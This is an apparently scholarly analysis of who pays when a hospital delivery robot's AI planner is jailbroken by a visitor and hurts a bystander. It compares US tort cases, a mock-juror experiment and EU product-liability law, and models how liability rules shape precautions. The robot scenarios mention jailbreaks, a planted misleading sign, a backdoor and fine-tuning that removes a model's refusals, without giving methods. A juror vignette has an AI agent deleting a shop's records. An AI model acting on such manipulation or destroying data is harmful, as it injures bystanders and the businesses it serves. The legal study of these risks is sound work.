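A 1985 report by the Port Authority's Office of Special Planning described how a driver could park a vehicle with a time bomb in the World Trade Center's public garage and leave by lift. It recommended ending public parking there. Management refused, partly to avoid losing revenue, although the public used only 400 of the 2,000 spaces. In 2005 a jury assigned 68% of the fault for the 1993 bombing to the Port Authority and 32% to the terrorists.

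The exact split in the verdict, which newspapers called absurd, mattered less than it seemed to because of a threshold in New York law. With 68% of the fault, the Port Authority owed the victims' full losses, just as it would have with 51%. The victims' lawyer had openly asked the jurors for at least 51%, according to the trial judge, Figueroa (2007), in *Steering Committee v Port Auth*.

The Port Authority wanted a share of no more than 20%. It relied on two New York subway cases in which appeals courts had limited the transit authority's share to 20%. In one, a clerk slept through an assault. In the other, a driver entered a station too fast to avoid a man who had been pushed onto the track. Figueroa distinguished these cases because the subway employees had made mistakes, whereas the Port Authority's managers had knowingly disregarded the danger.

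Lippman agreed on appeal. The attackers in the subway cases hadn't relied on anyone's carelessness, while the bombers had planned their attack around the open garage. Lippman added that the wickedness of a crime can increase, rather than reduce, the blame for carelessly enabling it. An integrator whose managers rejected a guard its engineers had recommended, to save $150 per robot, would look much like the Port Authority. The nurse who forgot to turn the guard back on would look more like the sleeping clerk.

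The victims then began to prove their individual losses. Sebok (2008), in *A New York Appeals Court Allows Victims of the 1993 World Trade*, estimated that damages for 55 victims could total up to $100 million. A jury awarded one of them, Antonio Ruiz, $824,100. In 2011, New York's highest court reversed the judgment. Jones, writing for the majority in *In the Matter of World Trade Center Bombing Litigation*, held that the Port Authority was immune because its security decisions were discretionary and part of a governmental function. NBC New York reported that the vote was 4–3 and that most of the claims had already settled. The court declined to rehear the case in 2012.

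The 68% therefore never became a final judgment in Ruiz's case, but the majority reversed because of governmental immunity, not because the jury had blamed a careless party more than a deliberate one. A private integrator or developer can't claim that immunity. A public hospital might try, though courts could well regard delivering supplies as an ordinary business activity. If the hospital succeeded, the bystander would have one fewer party to collect from.

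### *Benavides v. Tesla*

On April 25, 2019, George McGee was driving a Tesla Model S in Key Largo, Florida, with its Autopilot driver-assistance system on. He dropped his phone and bent down to find it. Electrek reports that the car ran a stop sign and a flashing red light at about 62 mph and hit a parked SUV. The crash killed Naibel Benavides Leon, aged 22, and severely injured her boyfriend, Dillon Angulo.

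In August 2025, a federal jury found Tesla 33% responsible and McGee responsible for the rest, according to Claims Journal (2026). Tesla owed $243 million, of which $200 million was punitive damages. The remaining $43 million or so was Tesla's third of roughly $130 million in compensatory damages. Florida generally uses several liability, so Tesla doesn't have to cover McGee's share.

In the running case, the division of fault doesn't reduce punitive damages. A developer with 10% of the fault owes $200,000 in compensation under several liability, but it could owe far more in punitive damages if emails showed that it knowingly ignored attacks on robots. *Benavides* is a weaker guide to how a jury would treat an attacker, because McGee was careless, and jurors may well assign a larger share of the fault to someone who set out to hurt people.

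Judge Beth Bloom upheld the verdict in February 2026, finding that the evidence "more than supports" it, as Insurance Journal (2026) reports. Tesla appealed to the Eleventh Circuit, a federal appeals court, where the case was still pending in July when business groups filed briefs. One brief, described in the U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *Benavides v. Tesla, Inc* (2026), objects to a duty to adopt "non-standard automotive features". A ruling that accepted this argument would help an integrator that left out a guard. Another brief, according to WLF's *Benavides v. Telsa, Inc* (2026), argues that Tesla's conduct wasn't reprehensible enough to justify any punishment.

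### How mock jurors divide fault when an AI is involved

Real verdicts don't reveal how much jurors blame the AI itself, because a court can't assign it a share. Nguyen and colleagues tested this in an online experiment with 199 American adults. Each participant judged two of four invented cases about a $100,000 loss. In none of them had the victim, the person using the AI or the company behind it intended the loss:

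- A scammer used a cloned voice to fake a kidnapping.
- A man with kidney disease followed a friend's AI-written diet plan, along with the friend's own advice to fast.
- A chatbot leaked an author's manuscript after an editor uploaded it.
- An AI agent deleted a shop's records from a server that the shop shared with a restaurant.

The participants divided the fault three times. In the first round, they could divide it among the victim, the person using the AI, the company that had built and deployed it, and the AI. Before the second round, the researchers explained that an AI can't legally bear fault and removed it from the list. Before the third, they explained how the shares would turn into money, and a calculator showed each participant the result. A randomly chosen third of the participants learned only rules without thresholds. The others learned one rule with a threshold, where a small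 change in a share could greatly change what the victim received.

Of the 190 participants who passed a comprehension check on both cases, 36% blamed the AI at least once in the first round. They did so more often in the manuscript and data-loss cases, where the AI had clearly contributed to the harm. After the AI was removed, participants often moved its share to someone other than the company. For example, three participants started with 10% for the victim, 40% for the company, 35% for the user and 15% for the AI. One moved the whole 15% to the company. Another ended up with 25% for the victim, 30% for the company and 45% for the user.

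In 71 of the 97 responses that had blamed the AI, at least some of the AI's share went to the victim or the user. Much of this came from scaling up the remaining shares, but in 26 of 95 responses the victim or the user received more than proportional scaling would have given them. If something similar happened in the running case, jurors inclined to blame the robot might blame the visitor more. Under several liability, each percentage point moved from a company to the visitor would cost the bystander $20,000.

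The shares otherwise followed the facts quite closely. Nearly everyone assigned the company zero in the kidnapping and diet cases, which the researchers had written so that the company did not cause the harm. In the manuscript and data-loss cases, more than half of the responses examined assigned it between 25% and 50%. Victims often got large shares. The man who ignored a warning about his kidneys got an average of 64%, and the shop owner who had kept no backups got 41%. Jurors would have much less reason to blame a bystander injured by a robot in a hospital corridor.

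Learning about a threshold had little visible effect. The table shows the estimated increase in findings on the side of the threshold that favoured the victim, compared with the findings of participants who learned only rules without thresholds.

| Rule the participants learned | Increase (percentage points) | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Any company at fault can owe the whole award | 0.6 | −6.4 to 7.5 |
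| A victim with any fault gets nothing | 2.2 | −2.3 to 6.6 |
| A victim with at least 50% of the fault gets nothing | 4.7 | −3.0 to 12.5 |
| A company with at least 51% of the fault can owe the whole award | 6.8 | −1.3 to 14.9 |

No single effect was statistically significant, but the four combined gave a significant increase of 3.9 points. Only 10 of 258 responses crossed the threshold after the participant had learned of it, compared with 3 of 131 in the other group. Some crossings look deliberate. One participant raised the company's share from 10% to exactly 51%, assuming that the company had promised to keep the manuscript safe, although nothing in the case suggested this. Another cut a victim's share from 50% to 49% and gave essentially the same reasons as before.

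Nguyen and colleagues conclude that jurors are unlikely to invent fault to get a victim paid. The experiment only partly supports this. The intervals are wide enough to include a sizeable effect, especially for the 51% rule. Participants also saw their previous answers before each new round, which probably made them more consistent, and no lawyer urged them to reach 51%, whereas one did urge jurors to do so in the World Trade Center trial.

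The experiment has other limits as a guide to robot cases. All the participants had a university degree, and they decided alone, whereas real jurors deliberate. None of the cases involved a robot, and only the diet case involved a physical injury. The participants never had to give a share to a deliberate wrongdoer, because the scammer in the kidnapping case was not on the list. In every case, one company had both built and deployed the AI, so the experiment can't show how jurors would divide fault between a developer and an integrator.

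### Contracts between the companies

Companies can agree in advance to shift the loss, so the jury's division often does not determine who finally bears it. In an indemnity clause, one company promises to reimburse another for certain claims. A liability cap limits how much one company can owe the other.

Suppose a court reallocates the attacker's share, so that the integrator pays the bystander $1 million, the hospital $600,000 and the developer $400,000. The developer's terms require the integrator to indemnify it for injuries caused by the robot. The indemnity doesn't change the $2 million the bystander receives, but it shifts the developer's $400,000 to the integrator, which then bears $1.4 million. If the contract caps the indemnity at $250,000, the developer bears $150,000 and the integrator $1.25 million.

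Like the developer's terms of use, these clauses don't bind the bystander. The developer can't refuse to pay the bystander just because the integrator promised to deal with such claims, and a liability cap agreed between the two companies doesn't limit the bystander's award. The hospital can give up its own right to sue the integrator, but not the bystander's.

An indemnity from the integrator protects the developer only if the integrator can pay. If the integrator is a small firm that fails after a few accidents, the developer has to pay the bystander without being reimbursed, and under joint and several liability it could owe the whole $2 million. A cautious developer would therefore ask to see the integrator's insurance. Courts also tend to read indemnities narrowly when a company seeks reimbursement for its own negligence, and many states require the contract to state clearly that it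 covers such negligence.

A contract can also undo part of the hospital's protection under workers' compensation. An injured nurse can't sue the hospital, but can sue the integrator. In many states, the integrator can then make the hospital reimburse it if the hospital has expressly agreed in writing to indemnify it for such claims. A purchasing manager could accept this obligation unknowingly by signing the integrator's standard terms without reading them.

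## Deciding the same case under European Union law

If the hospital were in the European Union, the bystander would rely mainly on the revised Product Liability Directive, *Directive (EU) 2024/2853* (2024). It makes manufacturers compensate people injured by defective products, even if the manufacturers were careful. It also settles several points that American courts still dispute: software is a product, an injured person can sue the maker of a defective component, and an attacker's involvement doesn't reduce what a manufacturer owes. The companies' main remaining argument is that neither the robot nor the model was defective.

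### When and where the new rules apply

A directive requires each member state to pass its own law. Under Article 2(1), this one covers products that companies place on the market or put into service after 8 December 2026. The date was 9 December until the European Union's *Corrigendum to Directive (EU) 2024/2853* (2026) changed it in May. The previous directive, from 1985, still covers older products (Article 21). A robot that the hospital bought in November 2026 would therefore fall under the old rules even if it hit someone in 2028.

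A software update could bring an old robot under the new rules if it changes the robot's planner enough. Under recital 40 of the European Union's *Directive on liability for defective products* (2024, final text before signature), an update that substantially modifies a product counts as a new supply of that product on the day of the update. Recitals are numbered explanations that courts use to interpret the directive's articles.

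At least four of the 27 member states have passed laws implementing the directive. Reed Smith's *EU Product Liability Directive* (2026), a law firm's survey from less than four months before the deadline, listed Hungary, Croatia and Lithuania as finished. Twelve countries had draft legislation, seven had taken early steps, and Greece, Luxembourg, Malta, Portugal and Spain had made no known public progress. Germany, one of the twelve, passed its law on 8 October and published it on 27 October, according to Januschewsky's *Neue Produkthaftung* (2026). Austria still had only a ministry draft on 4 December. Other countries may have finished during the autumn.

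An injured person generally can't enforce a directive directly against a private company. If a country is late in putting the directive into national law, the bystander would have to rely on judges to interpret the old national law in line with the directive, as far as the old law's wording allows, or sue the state for the delay. The analysis below assumes that the integrator sold the robot in 2027 in a country where the new law was in force.

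### The model as a product

Article 4(1) includes software in the definition of a product. Under recital 13, this applies whether the software is stored on a device, runs in the cloud or is supplied as a service. The developer therefore cannot rely on one of its better arguments under American law, that it provides a service rather than a product.

Even if a judge did see the hosted planner as a service, it could still count as a component of the robot. Article 4(4) treats a "related service" as a component, and Article 4(3) defines a related service as a digital service without which a product can't perform one of its functions. Recital 17 gives the example of a voice assistant that lets people control a product by speaking to it. The planner is at least as clear a case, because the robot can't make deliveries without it.

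A developer that publishes its weights might still compare them to "the mere source code of software", which recital 13 excludes as information, along with e-books. Although no court has ruled on it, the comparison is weak because weights direct the robot when someone runs them, and according to the recital, software is a product partly because it can cause damage "through its execution".

### Whom the bystander can sue

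The integrator is liable as the manufacturer of the robot under Article 8(1)(a). It is also liable for any defective component that it built in or agreed to, so it can't avoid liability by blaming the model.

The developer is liable under Article 8(1)(b) if its model was defective and made the robot defective. American law can also hold a component supplier liable for substantially participating in the integration. The directive has no equivalent rule, so in variant B the help that the developer's staff gave the integrator would not by itself make the developer liable. A component maker can escape liability by proving that the fault lay in the design of the finished product, but the staff's help would weaken that defence.

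When the developer or robot maker is outside the EU, as many are, Article 8(1)(c) also lets the bystander sue the importer or the manufacturer's authorised representative, and sometimes the company that stored and dispatched the product. A robot usually has an importer, but it is less clear who, if anyone, imports a model that runs in an American data centre.

The hospital only uses the robot, so a claim against it depends on national law. Switching off the guard in variant C probably doesn't change that. Under Article 8(2), someone who substantially modifies a product counts as its manufacturer only if they then supply it again or put it into service. The hospital went on using a robot that was already on the market.

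### Whether the robot or the model was defective

A product is defective under Article 7(1) if it lacks the safety that a person is entitled to expect or that the law requires. Recital 30 makes the test objective and refers to the public at large, so a European court can ask what the public is entitled to expect of a robot in a hospital corridor. American courts, by contrast, have trouble deciding whether to use the expectations of the injured person or the buyer.

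The bystander doesn't have to describe a safer design. Evidence of one would still help, but under Article 7(3) a court can't find a product defective solely because a better one exists. A rival model's refusal of the visitor's request would not by itself prove the developer's model defective. Under recital 31, a warning doesn't cure a defect, so an integrator that told the hospital that its guard misses one attack in 20 could still be liable for harm from an attack the guard missed.

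Article 7(2) lists circumstances that a court must consider, and four of them matter most here:

- **Reasonably foreseeable use (b).** The court considers how people can be expected to use the robot, including some kinds of misuse.
- **The moment of control (e).** If the manufacturer keeps control after the sale, the court looks at the product's safety when that control ended, rather than only on the day of sale.
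- **Safety requirements (f).** These include cybersecurity requirements that affect safety.
- **Protective purpose (i).** If a product exists to prevent damage, its failure to do so counts against it. This would apply to a guard that another company had supplied as a separate component.

The companies will argue that the visitor's conduct was not a reasonably foreseeable use. Recital 31 treats misuse as reasonably foreseeable use if it is "not unreasonable under the circumstances", and gives a distracted machine operator and children as examples. That would cover a 12-year-old who tells the robot to play chase. But recital 46, which explains when a court may presume a defect, limits foreseeable use to what could result from "lawful and readily predictable human behaviour", and ramming someone with a cart isn't lawful.

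The bystander would do better to call the weakness a cybersecurity vulnerability. Under recital 32, a vulnerability can make a product defective, and recital 55 expressly addresses a third party exploiting one. The parties would then dispute whether persuading a robot counts as exploiting a vulnerability. A robot that takes orders from anyone within earshot has poor access control, which is a familiar security flaw. A vulnerability is harder to argue if the robot accepts orders only from authorised staff and one of them persuades it with a clever story.

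The developer can also argue that the public has no particular expectations of a planner it never sees. Recital 32 weakens this argument too, because it recognises a "legitimate expectation" that a product's software and algorithms will prevent hazardous behaviour. Even so, the case that the robot was defective is stronger than the case that the model was, because the integrator knew that the robot would carry loads past patients and visitors and could have fitted a guard.

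### Getting the records and proving the case

Many European countries give a claimant much less access to an opponent's documents than American courts do. Under Article 9, a bystander who presents enough evidence to make the claim plausible can ask the court to order the integrator and the developer to disclose relevant evidence. The order must be necessary and proportionate. The court can protect trade secrets, for example by limiting who sees the model's test results, and can require the companies to present technical material in an understandable form. Under Recital 42, the evidence also includes documents that a company must create by compiling or classifying what it already has, so a developer might have to turn raw server logs into a readable timeline.

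According to Reed Smith, Belgium's government has acknowledged that this duty goes beyond the country's existing rules on producing documents. The firm also warns that in many member states companies can't keep communications with their in-house lawyers confidential. So the judge could see an email in which the integrator's in-house lawyer worried about the missing guard.

Article 9 applies to defendants, and recital 43 leaves evidence from third parties to national law. If the hospital isn't a defendant, the bystander may have to use a different procedure to get the corridor video.

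The bystander still has to prove the defect, the injury and the causal link between them (Article 10(1)), but the court must presume some of this in certain situations. The companies can rebut any of these presumptions.

| Article | What the bystander shows | What the court presumes |
|---|---|---|
| 10(2)(a) | A company failed to disclose relevant evidence | Defect |
| 10(2)(b) | The product broke a mandatory safety rule meant to prevent this kind of harm | Defect |
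| 10(2)(c) | An obvious malfunction caused the harm during reasonably foreseeable use or under ordinary circumstances | Defect |
| 10(3) | The product is defective and the harm is typical of that defect | Causal link |
| 10(4) | Proof is excessively difficult, and a defect or causal link is likely | Defect, causal link or both |

The last presumption is the most useful against an opaque model. Recital 48 mentions machine learning as a source of complexity and notes that national law often requires proof to a high degree of probability. If proof is excessively difficult, the bystander has to show only that a defect or causal link is likely. The bystander doesn't have to explain how the AI system works to establish that difficulty. Finland and Sweden have proposed less demanding wording than "excessive difficulties", and Reed Smith doubts that the directive clearly permits such wording.

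The presumption for obvious malfunctions is less certain to apply in the base case, because the companies will argue that the robot was under attack and that neither the use nor the circumstances were ordinary. In variant D, the porter asked for a normal delivery, so the bystander has a good argument that the malfunction happened during foreseeable use.

Missing records can also help the bystander. Under recital 46, a robot is presumed defective if it lacks the logging equipment the law requires. Because a company can't disclose a record it never made, the bystander benefits only if another law required the log.

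### What the attacker's involvement changes

Article 13(1) bars courts from reducing or rejecting a manufacturer's liability because a third party also contributed to the harm. The visitor's conduct can still matter when the court decides whether the robot was defective. Once the court has found a defect that helped cause the injury, the companies can't use the attack to reduce the award. Under American law, a company could still argue superseding cause and ask the jury to assign the visitor half the fault.

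Under Article 12(1), companies liable for the same damage are jointly and severally liable, so the bystander could collect the whole $2 million from either the integrator or the developer, even if the attacker could not pay. The company that paid could then seek a contribution from the other under national law (Article 14).

The injured person's own fault can still reduce or eliminate the award (Article 13(2)). This would affect an inattentive bystander, and an injured attacker even more.

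Contracts can't limit what the bystander receives (Article 15), but they can affect who finally pays. Under Article 12(2), the integrator can't recover money from a small software company that supplied a defective component if it waived that right in their contract. A start-up that sells guards could use this rule, but the developer of a leading foundation model is far too large.

### Defences and updates

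The developer's most promising defence in the base case is Article 11(1)(f). A component maker isn't liable if it proves that the finished product is defective because of that product's design or its manufacturer's instructions. This is close to Ng's argument about the electric motor, and the developer would blame the robot's open microphone and missing guard. The defence is weaker if the model was also unusually easy to jailbreak, and the article has no explicit rule for cases where the robot's design and the model both contributed. The developer has the burden of proof, so it should lose if the court can't decide.

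Manufacturers can also escape liability if scientific and technical knowledge was not advanced enough for anyone to discover the defect (Article 11(1)(e)). Under Recital 52, the standard is the most advanced accessible knowledge, not what the manufacturer knew. The defence is weak for an ordinary robot jailbreak because such jailbreaks are already public knowledge. It is stronger for the backdoor in variant E if no available test could have found it. Article 18 lets member states exclude the defence. Reed Smith reports that Finland will continue to exclude it, while Germany keeps it except for genetic engineering products.

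A manufacturer normally has a defence if the defect probably arose after the sale (Article 11(1)(c)). Article 11(2) removes this defence when the defect comes from software, a related service or a missing safety update within the manufacturer's control. Under Article 4(5), control includes being able to supply updates. In the base case, the developer can change the model at any time and the integrator has agreed to its use, so neither could easily avoid liability by showing that the robot was safe when the hospital bought it and that last month's version of the model introduced the weakness.

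Recital 51 states that the directive doesn't oblige anyone to provide updates, yet a manufacturer can be liable for harm caused by its failure to provide one. It isn't liable on that ground if it supplied the update and the owner failed to install it. So if the hospital ignored an update that would have stopped the attack, the bystander couldn't hold the manufacturers liable for failing to supply one. The bystander could still argue that the robot was defective when the integrator sold it, and Article 13(1) would then prevent the hospital's carelessness from reducing the award.

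### Free models and modified models

The directive doesn't apply to free and open-source software developed or supplied outside a commercial activity (Article 2(2)). If a university published such a model and an integrator built it into the hospital robot, the university would not be liable under the directive, but the integrator would be, even for a defect in the model (recital 15). The bystander could usually still sue a solvent defendant, but the integrator could not recover its loss from the university under the directive.

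Software doesn't qualify for the exclusion just because it is free. Article 4(7) covers products that a business supplies free of charge, and recital 14 describes open-source licences as letting anyone run, study, change and share the software. A company that gives away weights to sell cloud computing is probably acting commercially, and a licence that restricts certain uses may not count as open source at all. Januschewsky, who builds software for a small Austrian business, thinks, with some doubt, that even a free tool on a company's website would fall outside the exclusion.

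In Variant A, the integrator fine-tunes the weights, which may also be a substantial modification. If relevant product safety law sets no threshold, a change is substantial under Article 4(18) when it alters the product's original performance, purpose or type in a way the manufacturer didn't foresee in its first risk assessment, and also creates a new hazard, changes the nature of the hazard or increases the risk. Training away a model's refusals could well qualify. The integrator would then count as the manufacturer of the modified model as well as of the robot.

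The developer would argue that the defect didn't exist in the original weights. Article 11(1)(c) requires the developer to show only that the defect probably arose later. If tests showed that fine-tuning accounted for 75% of the successful attacks, as in the earlier example, that should be enough.

But the developer could lose that defence by encouraging fine-tuning. Under Article 4(5), a modification that a manufacturer authorises or consents to is within its control, and Article 11(2)(d) removes the defence for substantial modifications within its control. An open licence that expressly permits modification looks like consent, although Recital 18 suggests otherwise by saying that merely making integration technically possible, or not prohibiting it, isn't consent to integration. Courts may well read "consent" narrowly, because it would be odd to hold a developer answerable for everything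 strangers did to weights it had published.

### What the withdrawn AI Liability Directive would have added

The Product Liability Directive doesn't cover claims that someone was careless, such as a claim against the hospital for leaving the guard off. In 2022 the European Commission proposed an AI Liability Directive for such claims. It withdrew the proposal in 2025 as part of a drive to simplify EU law, according to *Von der Leyen’s centrist allies clash over AI liability rules* (Stanciuc, 2026).

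The proposal would have left each country's definition of fault alone and made such claims easier to prove. A court could have ordered the provider or user of a high-risk AI system to disclose evidence, and would have presumed a breach of duty if that provider or user refused. If a claimant established a relevant fault, the court could also have presumed that the fault influenced the AI's output, provided this was reasonably likely and the output had led to the harm. For AI that wasn't high-risk, this second presumption would have applied only if the causal link was excessively difficult to prove.

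In variant C, these rules might have helped the bystander get the hospital's records and connect the disabled guard to the robot's plan. They would have mattered less against the integrator, because the Product Liability Directive already gives claimants similar help with evidence.

National law now decides whether the hospital is liable, which Mozilla says leaves fragmented rules across 27 countries. German law generally requires proof of fault, whereas French civil law can hold the keeper of an object liable for harm the object causes, even if no fault is proved. National law also governs the claim against the visitor and any negligence claim against the developer. In October 2026, Socialist and Green members of the European Parliament called for new AI liability rules, and centre-right members replied that the AI Act was enough.

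### Safety laws as evidence of a defect

Breaking a mandatory safety rule can create a presumption of defect under Article 10(2)(b), so the bystander's lawyer would check three other EU laws.

| Law | When it applies | What could help the bystander |
|---|---|---|
| Machinery Regulation | From 20 January 2027 | Control systems must withstand reasonably foreseeable malicious attempts by third parties that could create a hazard |
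| Cyber Resilience Act | Reporting duties since 11 September 2026; most other duties from 11 December 2027 | Manufacturers must handle vulnerabilities and report those that attackers are actively exploiting |
| AI Act | Duties for new general-purpose models since 2 August 2025; high-risk duties later | Developers of the most powerful models must test them against attack; high-risk systems must resist manipulation and keep logs |

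The Machinery Regulation fits the running case best, because it deals directly with attacks that make a machine physically dangerous. It also requires records of certain safety decisions that software makes. However, a robot sold in the six weeks after 8 December 2026 would fall under the new liability rules but the older machinery rules.

The Cyber Resilience Act could supply evidence about older robots because its reporting duties also cover products that were on the market before 11 December 2027, as the European Union's *Rectificatif au règlement (UE) 2024/2847* (2025) confirms. If a report showed that attackers were already exploiting the robot's speech interface, the integrator would find it hard to argue that the next attack was unexpected.

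The AI Act is the least certain of the three. Stanciuc reports that a package of amendments, the AI omnibus, delayed a core part of the Act, its high-risk duties. These now appear to start on 2 December 2027 for uses that the Act itself lists, and on 2 August 2028 for AI in products that other EU safety laws cover. Robots may receive their AI requirements mainly through the Machinery Regulation. A breach by the model's developer wouldn't automatically create the presumption, because the rule breached must be a product safety requirement that protects against the kind of harm the bystander suffered.

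### The likely results in the EU and the United States

No court has yet applied the new directive to a robot, so the European results below are predictions based on its text. The American results vary by state.

| Case | European Union | United States |
|---|---|---|
| Base case: visitor jailbreaks a hosted model | Integrator probably liable for the full award. Developer liable too if the model was defective and the robot's design wasn't to blame. | Integrator probably liable, but may owe only its own share. Claim against the developer plausible but harder, and the attack gives it further defences. |
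| Variant A: integrator fine-tunes and runs the model | Integrator probably liable for the full award. Developer probably not, unless the original weights were defective or it consented to the harmful change. | Integrator probably liable, but may owe only its own share. Developer probably not, unless the original weights were defective. |
| Variant D: a planted sign misleads the robot | Stronger than the base case, because the robot malfunctioned during an ordinary delivery. The attacker's role doesn't reduce the award. | Stronger than the base case on defect, but the attacker may still receive a large share of the fault. |

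The outcomes under EU and American law differ most when the attacker has no money. If half the fault is assigned to the attacker, the bystander collects $1 million in an American state with several liability, but could collect the full $2 million from the integrator alone in the EU. In a state with joint and several liability, the total is the same as in the EU.

A European court might, however, value the injury at less than $2 million. National law sets the amount, including whether the bystander gets anything for pain and suffering, and European awards for pain and suffering tend to be much lower. The directive also provides only for compensation, not for punitive damages such as the $200 million in *Benavides*. If a European court valued the same injury at $800,000, the bystander would collect all of it but still receive $200,000 less than in the American state whose law leaves half of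 the $2 million award unpaid.

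## Judging whether the rules make safety precautions worth paying for

Among the purposes of liability are compensating injured bystanders and preventing further injuries by making companies pay for harm they could have avoided. Victims can be compensated in full under a rule that gives the developer no reason to improve its model.

### Care and activity

Economists who study accidents usually try to minimise a total: what everyone spends on precautions plus the harm that still happens. Preventing every accident isn't the goal, because some precautions cost more than the harm they prevent. Shavell (2005), in *Liability for Accidents*, writes the total as

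x + p(x)h

where x is spending on care, p(x) is the probability of an accident at that level of care, and h is the harm an accident does. The best level of care, x*, makes the total as small as possible.

Strict liability makes a lone injurer pay for both precautions and accidents, so the injurer minimizes the total by spending x* on precautions. Under negligence, an injurer who spends x* owes nothing for accidents, while one who spends less owes damages for the full harm, so x* is again the cheapest choice. If courts work perfectly, both rules produce the same level of care.

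A court applying strict liability only has to measure the harm, while a court applying negligence also has to work out the right level of care and find out what the defendant did. Negligence therefore can't be used to enforce a precaution the court can't observe, such as how often a driver checks the mirror, which is Shavell's example. For a developer, the equivalent might be how attentively employees read alerts about suspicious requests. Strict liability gives the developer a reason to make sure they read carefully, even if no court would ever find out whether they did.

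The rules also affect how much of a risky activity people do. In *Strict Liability versus Negligence* (Shavell, 1980), careful taxi drivers under a negligence rule owe nothing for the accidents that care can't prevent. Their fares therefore leave out the cost of pedestrians' injuries, and people take too many taxis. Under strict liability, the fares would include that cost.

Robot prices work in the same way, but the amounts may be small. With guards on all 50 fleets in the running case, $10 million of expected harm remains each year, or $20 per robot. A hospital is unlikely to buy fewer robots if the price includes that $20 a year. Without guards the figure is $400, which might affect some purchases. The activity argument for strict liability is therefore fairly weak for a well-guarded delivery robot and stronger for a machine that stays dangerous however careful its makers are.

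Strict liability has a corresponding weakness because people who know they will be compensated have less reason to limit their exposure to the danger. Shavell proves that no liability rule based only on care and harm can lead both sides to choose the right level of activity, since each would have to bear the whole loss to do so. This weakness matters little in a hospital corridor, where visitors can hardly be expected to come less often because of the robots.

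### Finding whoever can prevent the harm most cheaply

Calabresi and Hirschoff (1972), in *Toward a Test for Strict Liability in Torts*, argue that a court should decide which party was best placed to judge whether a precaution was worth its cost and to act on that judgment. That party should then bear the accident costs. The court needn't make the judgment itself, which it may lack the information to do.

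A liability rule can leave precautions to the party who must spend more on them. Suppose an injurer could prevent a $100 accident for $5 and the victim could prevent it for $50. Under the old rule that careless victims recover nothing, the injurer might do nothing and rely on the victim to take care. The victim would then prevent the accident, but at a cost $45 higher than necessary.

For most attacks on the hospital's robots, the integrator is best placed to act. But Shavell points out that the idea of a single cheapest avoider assumes that one party's precaution is enough on its own. In the running case, one party's precaution isn't enough. Suppose the developer could halve the injuries, with or without guards, by spending $0.6 million a year on better training. Guards for all 500,000 robots would cost $75 million at the earlier price of $150 each.

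| Precautions | Yearly cost | Remaining harm | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | $0 | $200 million | $200 million |
| Better training only | $0.6 million | $100 million | $100.6 million |
| Guards only | $75 million | $10 million | $85 million |
| Both | $75.6 million | $5 million | $80.6 million |

The best result needs both companies to act. If the law put the entire cost on the integrators, they would have reason to fit guards, but the developer would have no direct reason to improve its training.

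The integrators could pay the developer to make the improvement, which would cost each of the 50 integrators $12,000 a year and save each one $100,000 in damages. They might not reach such a deal, because each would benefit even if only the others paid. They would also need to be able to tell that the new model was safer. Shavell similarly argues that if diners can't tell which restaurant kitchens are clean, a clean restaurant can't charge more, so it has no reason to spend money on hygiene. Robotics companies can test a model more easily than diners can inspect a kitchen, but its resistance to next year's attacks is hard to test.

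### What the developer would spend under each rule

Suppose the guards are in place and the integrators don't pay for the improvement. The developer has to decide whether to spend $0.6 million to cut the remaining harm from $10 million to $5 million.

| Rule | Developer's cost if it does nothing | Developer's cost if it improves the model | Does it spend? |
|---|---|---|---|
| The law shields component suppliers | $0 | $0.6 million | No |
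| It always pays 10% of the harm | $1.0 million | $1.1 million | No |
| It pays 10% only when careless | $1.0 million | $0.6 million | Yes |
| It always pays 20% of the harm | $2.0 million | $1.6 million | Yes |
| It always pays all of the harm | $10.0 million | $5.6 million | Yes |

A developer that always pays 10% of the harm would refuse to spend $0.6 million on an improvement that saves victims $5 million, more than eight times its cost, because its own liability would fall by only $0.5 million. If the developer pays only when it has been careless, the same spending removes its entire $1.0 million liability. The improvement is worth paying for if the developer's share is above 12% under the first rule, or above 6% under the second.

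Strict liability gives each defendant less incentive to take care when several defendants share the damages. This doesn't contradict Shavell's result that strict liability and negligence produce the same care, because that result concerns a single injurer who pays for all the harm.

The method of dividing damages can restore the developer's incentive to pay for a safety improvement. Suppose the attacker bears half the fault but has no money. If the court divides that half among the other parties in proportion to their fault, the developer's share of the damages rises from 10% to 20%, and the improvement becomes worth its cost. Courts adopted this rule to protect victims, but it would also prevent injuries in this case.

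*Efficiency, Fairness, and the Externalization of Reasonable Risks* proposes keeping the negligence rule when the parties to a voluntary transaction harm each other, but dividing liability for harm to third parties according to causal responsibility. A hospital visitor is a third party to the sale of both the robot and the model. Under the proposal, even a careful developer would have to contribute to the visitor's compensation. This seems fair to the visitor, but in this example it would lead to the improvement only if the developer's share was above 12%.

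### What happens when courts get it wrong

The example assumes that every victim sues and recovers in full, that lawsuits cost nothing, and that the developer chooses its cheapest option. Its most important assumption is that courts set the standard of care correctly, requiring the $0.6 million improvement and nothing more.

If a court wrongly accepts the existing model as good enough, the developer spends nothing on improving it. If the court demands too much, the developer may spend too much or nothing, depending on what the standard costs to meet. A developer would comply with a standard that cost $0.9 million, because paying damages would cost $1.0 million, even if the $0.3 million spent beyond the $0.6 million improvement bought almost no safety. If the standard cost $1.2 million, the developer would do nothing and pay the damages. It wouldn't make the $0.6 million improvement, because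 it would still count as careless and owe damages, bringing its total cost to $1.1 million.

Courts can also make mistakes when applying the right standard. Suppose they hold careless developers liable 90% of the time and careful ones 20% of the time. On average, doing nothing costs the developer $0.9 million and improving the model costs $0.7 million, so it improves the model. If courts instead hold 80% of careless developers and half of careful ones liable, doing nothing costs $0.8 million and improving the model costs $0.85 million, so the developer does nothing. Liability can still encourage precautions when courts make some mistakes, but they have to distinguish careful developers from careless ones fairly well.

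Proof of causation is an even bigger problem. The carelessness rule in the table makes a careless developer pay 10% of all the remaining harm, including injuries that would have happened even with the better model. If courts could identify and exclude those injuries, the developer would owe 10% of $5 million, or $0.5 million. The improvement costs more than that, so the developer wouldn't pay for it. If nobody could tell the injuries apart, each victim could show only a 50% chance that the improvement would have prevented the injury, which falls just short of "more likely than not", and the developer might pay nothing.

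Gabriel Weil, a legal scholar who favours strict liability, raises a similar objection to negligence. In Ramakrishnan's account of it, a victim may be able to show that a developer tested too little but not that more testing would have prevented the injury. Ramakrishnan replies that courts relax the rules of proof when those rules would defeat a whole group of deserving victims, as they did for people with asbestos-related cancers, and are more lenient about causation when the evidence of carelessness is strong. In the example, negligence outperforms a fixed 10% share only if courts do this.

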